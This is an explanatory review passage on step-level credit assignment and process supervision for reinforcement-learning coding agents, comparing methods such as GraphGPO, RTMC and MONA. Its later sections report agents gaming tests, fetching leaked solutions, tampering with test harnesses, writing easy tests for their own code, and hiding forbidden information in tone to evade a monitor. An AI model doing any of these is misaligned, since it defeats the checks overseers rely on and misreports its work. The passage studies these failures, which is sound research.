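A standard error of 5 points requires n = 0.5 / 0.05² = 200 rollouts from each state. That is enough to detect the patch's effect of −0.25, but an effect of 5 points would be only one standard error from zero.

At five minutes each, 200 rollouts for one state take almost 17 hours of sandbox and model time. Trajectories in Cui and colleagues' training run averaged 47 steps, and one of that length has 47 states to measure before the outcome is known. Scoring it would take 9,400 rollouts, or about 780 hours, though rollouts from later states are shorter, which might halve the time. The whole training run used 9,600 trajectories, only slightly more than the number of rollouts needed to score this one.

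Smaller samples still require many rollouts. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) considers sampling as many actions from every state as there are attempts in the group, which takes on the order of N²T rollouts for N attempts of T steps. With 16 attempts of 47 steps, one task needs 16 × 47 × 15 = 11,280 extra rollouts, and the standard error of a difference between success rates near 50% is still about 18 points.

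*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on household, shopping and search tasks. They use eight continuations per estimate, which raises the standard error to 25 points. They also include a control, a version of GRPO that uses the same extra compute for ordinary attempts. Any method that needs additional rollouts should have to beat this control, because a developer with enough compute for those rollouts could run more ordinary attempts instead.

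The developer must also restore the state exactly. Zhang warns that feeding the same text back to a model doesn't restore the environment, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results vary by chance. For a coding agent, the environment includes installed packages, running processes and cached files as well as the code.

Analysing old logs takes fewer resources, but Zhang proves that logs of text, actions and outcomes can be insufficient to show even whether a step raises or lowers the chance of success. Suppose a log omits whether a build cache was stale, the agent reinstalled its packages in exactly the runs where it was, and every run succeeded. The log would look the same whether reinstalling rescued those runs or was unnecessary there and would have broken the others.

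### Labels from sampled continuations

Developers can reduce the computation by sampling a few continuations from each of many states and training a scorer on the results. The scorer can average out some of the noise in its labels, and it can then score new steps without rollouts. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, popularized this approach for mathematics. It labels each step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. According to Setlur and colleagues, scorers trained on such automatic labels had improved on outcome scorers by only 1% to 2%, especially when used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

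Part of the problem may be that these scorers reward the chance of success after a step rather than how much the step changed that chance. In the date example, the run in the table would earn 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.95 + 1 = 3.05. A run that found the file, fixed `clamp_day` and submitted would earn 0.45 + 0.95 + 1 = 2.40. Each further round of patching `add_months` and reverting the patch would add another 0.65. The scores are accurate, but adding them up rewards the agent for taking more steps.

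Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this can be a serious error. They construct a task with total rewards between 0 and 1 in which the policy that maximizes such scores earns at least 1/3 of a point less than the best policy. They also prove that using the advantages of any fixed policy avoids this error, because the policy that maximizes their total also maximizes the original reward.

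Sampling continuations takes less compute in coding when a run has only one intermediate decision. *DeRL-SWE* uses a fixed pipeline in which a model names the location of the fault and then writes a repair. The model is first trained only to write repairs, given the correct locations. It then learns both stages together, and each location it proposes is rewarded according to how often the repairs sampled from it succeed. With four locations and eight repairs for each, a task would need only 32 repairs.

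The resulting 32-billion-parameter model resolved 47.4% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt and 61.8% when choosing among several patches. Those rates don't separate the effect of the credit method from that of the rest of the training. The design also drops the agent loop, so it can't assign credit to the roughly fifty steps of an ordinary trajectory.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues also score a step by how much it changes the chance of success, but they measure that change under a different policy, which they call the prover. The agent still takes the steps, and the prover only continues from the states the agent reaches, to show whether a step made the problem easier to solve.

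A prover is useful if its chance of success differs clearly between the agent's good and bad steps. A very weak prover fails after any step, and a very strong one succeeds even after a pointless step. One convenient way to make a prover is to give the agent K attempts and count a success if any works. If the agent's chance of success in one attempt is Q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The next table shows how three provers would rate a step that raises the agent's chance from 5% to 10%.

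| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, one attempt | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points |
| Best of 4 attempts | 18.5% | 34.4% | 15.8 points |
| Best of 64 attempts | 96.2% | 99.9% | 3.6 points |

Setlur and colleagues ran search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model and found that a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. A prover can even be weaker than the agent. When they used reinforcement learning to train models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the best prover for both was the smaller model as it was before that training.

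They trained a scorer to predict progress under the prover and added its scores to the outcome reward. On mathematics problems, both models were more than 7 percentage points more accurate than models trained with an outcome scorer, and needed roughly one sixth of the training samples to match those models' accuracy. The two models also solved some problems that the original model had missed in 256 attempts.

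The method influences training because it credits each step only with its own progress. If each step also received credit for all later progress, the average update would again match that of the outcome reward. But crediting only immediate progress can mislead the agent. If a weak prover is more likely to succeed after a patch to `add_months`, but the agent would do better by fixing `clamp_day`, the prover's scores steer the agent towards the patch. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers that benefit from broadly the same steps as the agent.

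All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where continuing from an intermediate step only requires generating more text. In coding, each continuation would also need a sandbox. For small budgets, Setlur and colleagues recommend covering many different states with a few continuations each. Reducing the noise in each label is worthwhile only with a larger budget.

### Runs that pass through the same state

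If two attempts in a GRPO group reach the same state and then take different actions, their outcomes provide evidence about which action is better without further rollouts. GiGPO (2025) groups all the steps taken from the same state and compares the final rewards of their runs, discounted by the number of steps remaining.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, object that this still scores a step by the outcome of its own run. Their method, GraphGPO, merges all runs into a graph in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow. It then finds the shortest route from each state to success, even if the route combines parts of different runs. An action that leads to a state d steps from success earns ω^(d + 1), where ω is a constant below 1.

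Suppose only two agents attempt the date issue, and the state consists of the code and the file on the screen. The first agent reads a dozen time-zone files, opens the file containing `clamp_day`, fixes the function and submits. The second opens that file immediately but then patches `add_months` and fails. Because only the first run succeeded, GiGPO gives the first agent's first time-zone read an advantage of +1 and the second agent's decision to open the right file an advantage of −1.

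GraphGPO ranks the two steps in the opposite order. Opening the right file leaves the agent two steps from success, so with ω at 0.9 it earns 0.9³ = 0.73. The first time-zone read leaves the agent 14 steps away and earns 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21.

GraphGPO measures a state's distance from success, which can differ from its chance of success. If one run in twenty recovers from a bad patch, GraphGPO treats the state after the patch as close to success, even though the other nineteen runs don't recover. Yao and colleagues instead estimate each state's value by averaging over the actions taken from it and the states they led to. They then credit a step with the change in value, slightly discounted, which is the reward described at the start of this section. They prove that this credit has a smaller average error than GiGPO's or GRPO's, but the proof assumes exact values, and eight or sixteen attempts give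 only rough estimates.

Cheng, He and colleagues tested GraphGPO on tasks where states often recur. The table gives success rates with small models of 1.5 billion parameters (3 billion for Sokoban).

| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores in a text simulation | 77.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| WebShop, finding products on a simulated shopping site | 71.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
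| Sokoban, pushing boxes on a 6 × 6 grid | 67.1% | 76.9% | 87.0% |

The extra computation took about a tenth of a second per update, while generating the attempts took 217 seconds. Gains on coding tasks were much smaller. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, each method improved on GRPO by less than two percentage points.

The likely reason is that two coding runs seldom reach the same state. When a state appears only once, GraphGPO gives the step taken from it no credit beyond what the whole run receives. A small grid has a limited number of positions, and Cheng, He and colleagues' agents remember only their two most recent steps, so two visits to the same position differ little. A coding agent keeps its whole history, and two agents looking at the same code may already have settled on different diagnoses.

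### A rollout tree for code

*RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) adapted the idea to repositories by ignoring some differences between runs. It summarizes a state by what the agent has done to each file, recording which blocks of 100 lines the agent has viewed, which edits it has made and how its tests turned out, but not the order in which it visited the files. Viewing a file with the editor counts the same as printing it from the command line.

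Runs with the same summary share a point in a tree. An action's estimated advantage at that point is the average return of the runs that took it minus the average return of all runs through the point. The researchers trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B with eight attempts per task and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, taking the majority result of three runs on each issue.

| Method | Resolved |
|---|---|
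| Before training | 46.8% |
| GRPO | 49.0% |
| GRPO with step rewards | 50.4% |
| RTMC | 52.2% |
| RTMC without the adjustment for rare states | 49.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that comparing runs at shared states can help a coding agent, but it is weak. RTMC resolved 16 more issues than GRPO and nine more than GRPO with step rewards. If the results were independent, the standard error of the 3.2-point lead over GRPO would also be about 3.2 points. Testing every method on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method.

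The adjustment for rare states matters because most states appeared in only one run. The average for such a state is just that run's own return, so the advantage is zero. RTMC therefore mixes in the success rate of the whole group, m, as if two more runs had passed through the state. Leaving aside discounting and step rewards, the advantage at a state visited once is

R − (R + 2m)/3 = ⅔(R − m)

R − m is the run's outcome minus the group's average, which is what GRPO uses before rescaling. At most states, RTMC therefore uses a weaker version of trajectory-level credit, and it can distinguish good steps from bad ones only where runs overlap. In one example with four successful and four failed runs, RTMC's credit had the opposite sign from that of GRPO with step rewards for 15% of steps in the successful runs and 3% of steps in the failed runs.

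More attempts or coarser summaries would create more overlap, but coarser summaries would also merge states that differ in ways that matter. The current summaries can be too fine. Two agents that fix `clamp_day` the same way but choose different variable names end up in different states, because the summary identifies an edit by its exact text.

RTMC also adds 0.05 whenever the agent runs a test after changing the code. Wang, Zheng and Xu call this potential-based shaping, but their formula adds the bonus for every repeat and never subtracts it. Twenty test runs would give a failed attempt about 0.91 after discounting, nearly as much as resolving the issue without testing. They don't describe any agent exploiting this. GRPO with step rewards had the same bonus, so the bonus can't explain RTMC's lead over that version, but it may explain part of the lead over plain GRPO.

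### Inferring step rewards from whole runs

Another approach avoids matching states altogether. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model to prefer successful runs to failed ones. The reward for an action a after history h compares the probability that this model gives the action with the probability under the agent's previous version:

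r = β log [P_scorer(a | h) / P_agent(a | h)]

The constant β sets the scale of the reward. Suppose β is 0.1. If the agent gave opening the file that contains `clamp_day` a probability of 0.2 and the scorer gives it 0.4, the reward is 0.1 × ln 2, or about +0.07. If the agent gave patching `add_months` a probability of 0.3 and the scorer gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.11. The method, iStar, retrains the scorer on the agent's latest runs throughout training, so the scorer has less time to go out of date.

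Adding iStar to RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, raised success on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5%, compared with 84.1% for GiGPO. On a visual version of Sokoban, iStar raised success from 86.3% to 91.7%. Liu and colleagues also tested it on simulated conversations but not on coding.

The training data shows the scorer only which of two whole runs was better, and many ways of dividing the credit among the steps fit that comparison. If the successful run also happened to list a directory first, the scorer may credit the listing. Accidental differences should cancel out over enough pairs of runs, but it isn't obvious how many pairs that takes when runs are long.

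Jia and colleagues study a closely related question in theory, where each step has a true reward but the data show only the total for each run. A learner can fit step rewards whose sums match those totals as closely as possible. The usual worry is that the data would have to cover the possible runs. With two choices at each of 50 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ of these, about a quadrillion, and a data set can contain only a tiny fraction.

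Their main theorem says that covering single steps is enough. If the different paths keep passing through the same states, random choices cover each action at each state about half the time, even though almost every complete run is missing. Runs that share a state combine different beginnings with different endings, so their totals also limit how far the learned rewards can be wrong for each part. In the bound, the error from using a fitted reward r̂ to judge a policy is at most proportional to

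H^(3/2) × √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often that action appears in that state in the data. If the data contain two choices equally often, C is at most 2. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in H.

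Those factors may matter in practice, because for a fixed error the number of runs in the bound grows with H³, which is 125,000 for 50 steps. A real learner may need far fewer runs than the bound. The theorem also assumes that a fixed policy collected the data in advance, that the data cover every action the new policy might take, and that the true reward is among the candidates.

The coverage assumption is the hardest to meet for a coding agent. Jia and colleagues note that when the state contains the entire text so far, covering states means covering whole runs, because the last state includes everything before it. The theorem then loses its advantage, for much the same reason that GiGPO has few states to compare. Summarizing the state, as RTMC does, could restore some overlap, but only if the discarded details don't affect what happens next.

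The theorem also compares two ways of reporting the same rewards. For an issue that the agent either resolves or doesn't, those rewards are zero until the last step, so reporting them step by step would add no information. So the theorem doesn't rule out that a good estimate of progress could speed up learning.

Coding agents trained by reinforcement learning also collect new data as they improve, and in that setting the theory is less favourable to learning from outcomes alone. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that works with only outcome feedback under certain conditions, but it also identifies problems that are fundamentally harder with this feedback, though easy with feedback on every step.

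### Correcting one turn in words

For some mistakes, a developer already knows what the agent should have done, and a numerical reward teaches it only indirectly. Cursor used a more direct method to train Composer 2.5, the version of its coding model released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error and carries on. One such error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward.

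During training, a short hint is inserted into the context at the faulty turn, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The hint makes the model less likely to call the missing tool and more likely to call a valid one. The model is then trained, on that turn only, to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to its probabilities with it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole trajectory continues alongside.

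No reward accumulates, so the agent can't gain by repeating a step. The hint can also be more informative than a score because it indicates what the agent should do instead. Cursor used the method for behaviour ranging from coding style to how the model communicates, but doesn't report its effect separately.

The method depends on finding the right turn and knowing what hint to write there. This is easy when a tool returns an error but much harder when the agent misdiagnoses a bug, since even strong models often fail to locate the first mistake in a run. A hint can also reveal too much. If it identified `clamp_day` as the faulty function, the model with the hint would go straight there, and training could teach the model without the hint to guess a location before looking for evidence. A reminder that the issue also mentions recurring dates would be safer, because the agent could have noticed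 that itself.

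## When the final tests are themselves a poor measure

Even a step reward that perfectly tracked the chance of resolving an issue would be only as good as the definition of "resolved". An issue counts as resolved when its tests pass, but many patches pass without being correct or fit to merge. Agents trained on test results can also learn to pass in ways their developers never wanted. Some researchers therefore want to judge an agent's steps to control how it reaches a result, even if it passes fewer tests.

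### Wrong patches that pass

In the date library, the partial fix fails only because someone wrote a test for `monthly_series`. Without that test, a patch to `add_months` alone would count as resolving the issue, and GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as the correct fix.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from Django, a web framework. The issue was a request to change how the `escape()` function formats its output. The developers also updated a second function to keep the two consistent. A patch that changed only `escape()` passed every test, because no test covered the URL processing that depends on its output.

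*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in such tests. A coverage gap means that no test runs the affected code, as in the Django case. A semantic blind spot means that a test runs the code but checks too little. A test that called `monthly_series` and checked only how many dates it returned would have this problem.

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary with the method. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes PatchDiff, an audit of 877 passing patches that three systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that 68 of the patches (8%) were incorrect. Automatically generated tests then flagged 260 patches that behaved differently from the developers' own. The full set of developers' tests had missed 215 of these.

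A patch can differ from the developers' version and still be correct. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 are typical of the flagged patches, between 8% and 28% of all 877 patches are both flagged and incorrect, depending on how many of the undecided ones are incorrect.

In *SWE-Proof* (2026), new tests overturned 26.8% of passing patches, which is near the top of that range. An adversarial auditor wrote tests for each patch, and a test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the developers' patch passed it. Some overturned patches may be acceptable alternatives, since the audit uses the developers' patch as its standard. The audit lowered the pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points when agents worked from formal specifications they had written themselves, but by 27.0 points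 with specifications in structured but non-formal language.

The recorded result of a test run can be wrong too. Another audit, UTBoost, changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified just by fixing the program that reads the test logs.

Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, not to define what every solution must do. If the developers' fix gave `clamp_day` an argument named `year`, and a test used that name, an equally good fix that named it `in_year` would fail.

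Bad tests are a particular problem for step rewards because these rewards can let an agent learn from groups in which every attempt fails. If those attempts failed because the tests don't match the issue, a reward for test progress would train the agent towards the wrong target. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built a judge that explores a task's repository and decides whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Poor-quality tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks an agent never solved than of those it solved often. When the team filtered out the poor tasks before training, results improved on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

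### What maintainers would merge

A patch can also fix the issue and still be unfit to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers disagree about what is good enough to merge, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' merge rates by this figure, so a raw rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

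Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. Only the first two reasons mean that the tests accepted a faulty patch. The tests were never meant to detect poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignores the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. The next model, Claude Opus 4, did only slightly better across the whole process, but many of its remaining failures were due to code quality.

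These results probably understate what agents can do in practice. Human contributors can normally revise a patch after a review, but each agent had only one attempt and no chance to revise. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write more acceptable code.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, so in these projects lenient tests seem to be a bigger problem than strict ones.

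Tests may still be the best main reward available, as Masud and colleagues advise. A score for similarity to the developers' patch would penalize valid alternatives even more often. But an agent trained only on test results is not rewarded for writing code that a maintainer would want to keep.

### Agents that learn to game the tests

A weak test does more harm in training than in evaluation, because training reinforces whatever passes it. The Qwen Team saw this when they trained Qwen-Turbo on repository repair. They had already removed known solution leaks from the tasks and disabled network access wherever a task didn't need it.

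An automated review of the training runs still found agents obtaining existing solutions instead of working out the repair. They did this in only 4.3% of runs, but those runs passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Runs where the agent tampered with the tests or the software that runs them passed less often than average. Protecting the environment apparently removed much of the reward for tampering, but not the reward for obtaining existing solutions.

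The team then added a monitor that checked each run for suspicious behaviour and penalized it. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results across SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual version. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
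|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, with flagged behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, without flagged behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The agent trained without the monitor passed the tests 7.7 percentage points more often than the agent trained with it, but over 40% of its successes involved a flagged shortcut. A developer who looked only at test results would miss the shortcuts and choose this agent. Late in its training, the share of unflagged successes fell sharply, while the test pass rate could stay high.

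The same monitor both penalized and counted the shortcuts, so the last row could include shortcuts it didn't detect. The reviewing agent reduces this risk but can't rule it out. The monitor can also count a success as suspicious when the agent would have fixed the bug anyway.

Other developers have had similar trouble. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another family of models, calls leaked solutions a recurring problem in repository repair. When its developers searched their training environments for exploits, they found many that they had not seen during training and had missed in their cleanup. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. It also cites an experiment in which just 1% cheating in the fine-tuning data led to severe reward hacking during later reinforcement learning.

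An agent that learns to game one set of tasks may do the same on others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and versions of it given character training, which tries to give a model lasting values or rules. The researchers trained all these models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, then tested them on new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming the tests. Character training did not prevent reward hacking on the new tasks. These tasks measure cheating in coding, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

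In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a much broader warning that people could gradually lose control to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, or to systems that seek influence. The coding results support the concern about measurable stand-ins but provide little evidence about a loss of control.

### The argument for supervising process

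Ought (2022), a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, proposed training process-based AI systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. A process-based system divides a task into parts that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning in each part, whereas an outcome-based system learns from its final results. The post credits its new ideas mainly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

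Ought gives examples from ordinary engineering and science. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its components and the plan for deploying it, even though they hadn't watched dozens of similar telescopes succeed or fail. Programmers likewise trust an algorithm partly because they can explain what each line does.

Ought gives two reasons to train AI this way. First, some important tasks, such as predicting the long-term effects of a policy, have no results to learn from, or none for decades. Second, a system that never learns from a measure of results has none to game. Such a measure can't fully distinguish things that are good from things that only seem good. As systems become more capable, Ought expects them to exploit this weakness whenever doing so is easier than doing the task well, with possibly catastrophic consequences.

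A process-based coding agent might have to justify its diagnosis before editing anything. On the date issue, it would explain why it blames `add_months`, and a reviewer could ask whether that diagnosis also accounts for the wrong recurring dates. The reviewer could find the mistake without any test for `monthly_series`.

Ought admits that outcome-based training is strongly appealing because training a whole system on one measure nearly always improves that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. A comment on Ought's post suggests that people's limited time might be better spent specifying outcomes than supervising complicated processes. For coding agents, this would mean writing better tests, and the audits of SWE-bench show that its tests could be much better.

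### Early comparisons in mathematics

The first experiments used mathematics, where people can easily check a final answer and can also check each line of working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared a model trained to imitate complete human solutions with one trained on whether its final answers were right. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time.

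Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, human reviewers found a mistake in 11.4% of those by the model trained on complete solutions and 19.8% of those by the other model. One flawed solution reached the correct answer, that someone needed 12 face masks, but included the claim that there are two days in a day. The reviewers often disagreed, so both percentages are rough. The figures are 4.8% and 7.9% if an error counts only when both reviewers found it.

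Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and rewarding process otherwise. They also caution that outcome rewards look better in mathematics than they would elsewhere, because a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. An agent repairing a repository can more easily make a mistake and still succeed. The study of agents' factual claims found a false claim in almost every successful run on SWE-bench Pro.

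*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a scorer on the labels. When this scorer chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On newer science and mathematics exam questions, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers.

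This experiment popularized process reward models, but the researchers used the scorer to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the scorer would work in training, where a scorer that selects well can still fail.

### Two aims for judging steps

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for labelling each step of a solution. The labels show where a solution went wrong, which makes credit assignment easier. They can also be used to reward reasoning that people approve of, which the researchers consider safer than relying on outcomes. Both uses are called "process supervision", but they have different aims and can require opposite rewards.

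If step rewards are meant to help the agent reach the outcome faster, the ideal reward for a step is the change it makes in the chance of passing the tests. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing, and finding a leaked solution raises this to 90%. The ideal reward for finding it is then +0.30. If step rewards are instead meant to limit how the agent reaches the outcome, searching for the solution should get a penalty, however much it helps the agent pass.

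The 1999 theorem on shaping shows that exact shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which protects an agent from settling for partial fixes. But if the best policy under the tests is to find a leaked solution, exact shaping leaves that unchanged too. A developer who wants to rule out using leaked solutions needs a reward that changes the best policy.

The Qwen Team's monitor is a reward of this kind, and so are the penalties that Li and Shi tested on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. They penalized agents for breaking rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding the penalties, a few demonstrations, and credit for following the rules reduced violations to almost zero while the success rate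 stayed high. A developer who measured only task success would have seen little benefit from the penalties.

### How MONA works

Rewarding approved steps doesn't necessarily limit an agent to approved plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step also gets credit for later rewards, so the agent can learn a series of steps that each look acceptable but together exploit the final measure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training, leaving out discounting, chooses the action at step t to maximize the sum of all rewards from then on:

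r_t + r_t₊₁ + r_t₊₂ + … + r_T

MONA maximizes only

rᴵ_t + rᴬ_t

Here rᴵ is any immediate reward for the action, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. Because approval takes later steps into account, the agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer can see why each step helps. But training never credits an action with later rewards, so the agent gains nothing from preparing an exploit that would raise its reward later.

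For this to work, the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step, which rules out rewards estimated from rollouts. Farquhar and colleagues tried such a reward on a loan application task, using a frozen model for the rollouts. The agent learned to pass forbidden information to the frozen model, and the reward hacking returned.

### Writing tests for one's own code

In MONA's coding experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a language model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program and received a reward based on the share of its own tests the program passed. The test-writing score had a tenth the weight of the program's score.

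The invented numbers below show the incentive, leaving out some small penalties.

| Tests the agent writes | Weighted score for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Correct but very easy | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits that step only with 0.09, which is the same for both. The program's reward trains only the program-writing step.

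Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary training and ten with MONA, using the same rewards. The agents given ordinary training learned to write simple tests that their own programs could easily pass. Their measured reward was high, but they did poorly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept hidden. The agents trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

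MONA removed the agents' reason to write worse tests but gave them no reason to write thorough ones. If thorough tests had contained more mistakes than easy ones, MONA would have favoured easy tests too. It also can't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing a program that fits the visible tests without solving the problem.

The set-up was also artificial because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer. It could already solve most such problems, and the instruction left room for training to improve it. A two-step experiment also provides little direct evidence about repairs that take fifty steps.

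### When overseers are wrong

An overseer can approve a bad step. Nearly every step in the failed repair of the date library looks reasonable, including the decision to blame `add_months`. An overseer who made the same misdiagnosis would approve the whole run. MONA would then train the agent to repeat the overseer's mistakes, though it would give the agent no reason to plan a multi-step deception.

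Within a single step, the agent still has an incentive to look better than it is. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes expects agents to start with honest explanations of why a step is useful. Training would gradually make the explanations more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false wherever the overseer couldn't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an agent manipulating people into giving it more power.

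Byrnes is more worried that an agent might develop long-term goals even if training rewards only the next step. Predicting the future helps an agent predict what an overseer will approve, and the agent could come to care about the future it predicts. Training would not correct this as long as the agent's goals also helped it win approval. Farquhar and colleagues likewise claim only that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking, not that it guarantees good behaviour.

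### The cost of approval

MONA should usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, since it doesn't optimize the total. But Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer scores each action by how well the overseer would do from the resulting state, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the overseer. The agent may still never find a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

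Byrnes thinks the disadvantage would be very large for advanced systems. Late in a project, a good decision may depend on everything the agent has learned so far, and an overseer who didn't know it all might reject the decision. Checking it properly could take as much work as repeating the project. A reviewer would face a smaller version of this problem when judging a decision that a coding agent made after forty steps of reading and testing.

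Approval can also work better than automatic measures. A reviewer who understands the plan can approve the change to `clamp_day` that temporarily breaks 40 tests, but a reward for test progress would penalize it.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to improve monitoring and detection of reward hacking first, and to keep MONA for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

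### Teaching an agent to hide

Monitoring can fail if the agent learns to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour, as the loan experiment shows. The agent first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the agent's score, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

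The agents trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet they scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. They had learned to convey the nationality through tone. In one example, the rewritten text described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. The scores of agents trained with MONA hardly changed, because their rewriting step got no credit for the later decision.

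In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agents still hid the nationality. This suggests that the penalty didn't teach them to hide it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment shows that an outcome reward can teach an agent to encode information that a monitor misses, but it is weaker evidence that penalizing visible reasoning causes the hiding.

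Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The Qwen Team's monitor carries this risk because its penalty is used in ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer could keep a second monitor out of the reward and use it only to check the agent. If the training monitor flagged fewer and fewer runs but the second monitor did not, the agent would probably be learning to hide its shortcuts.
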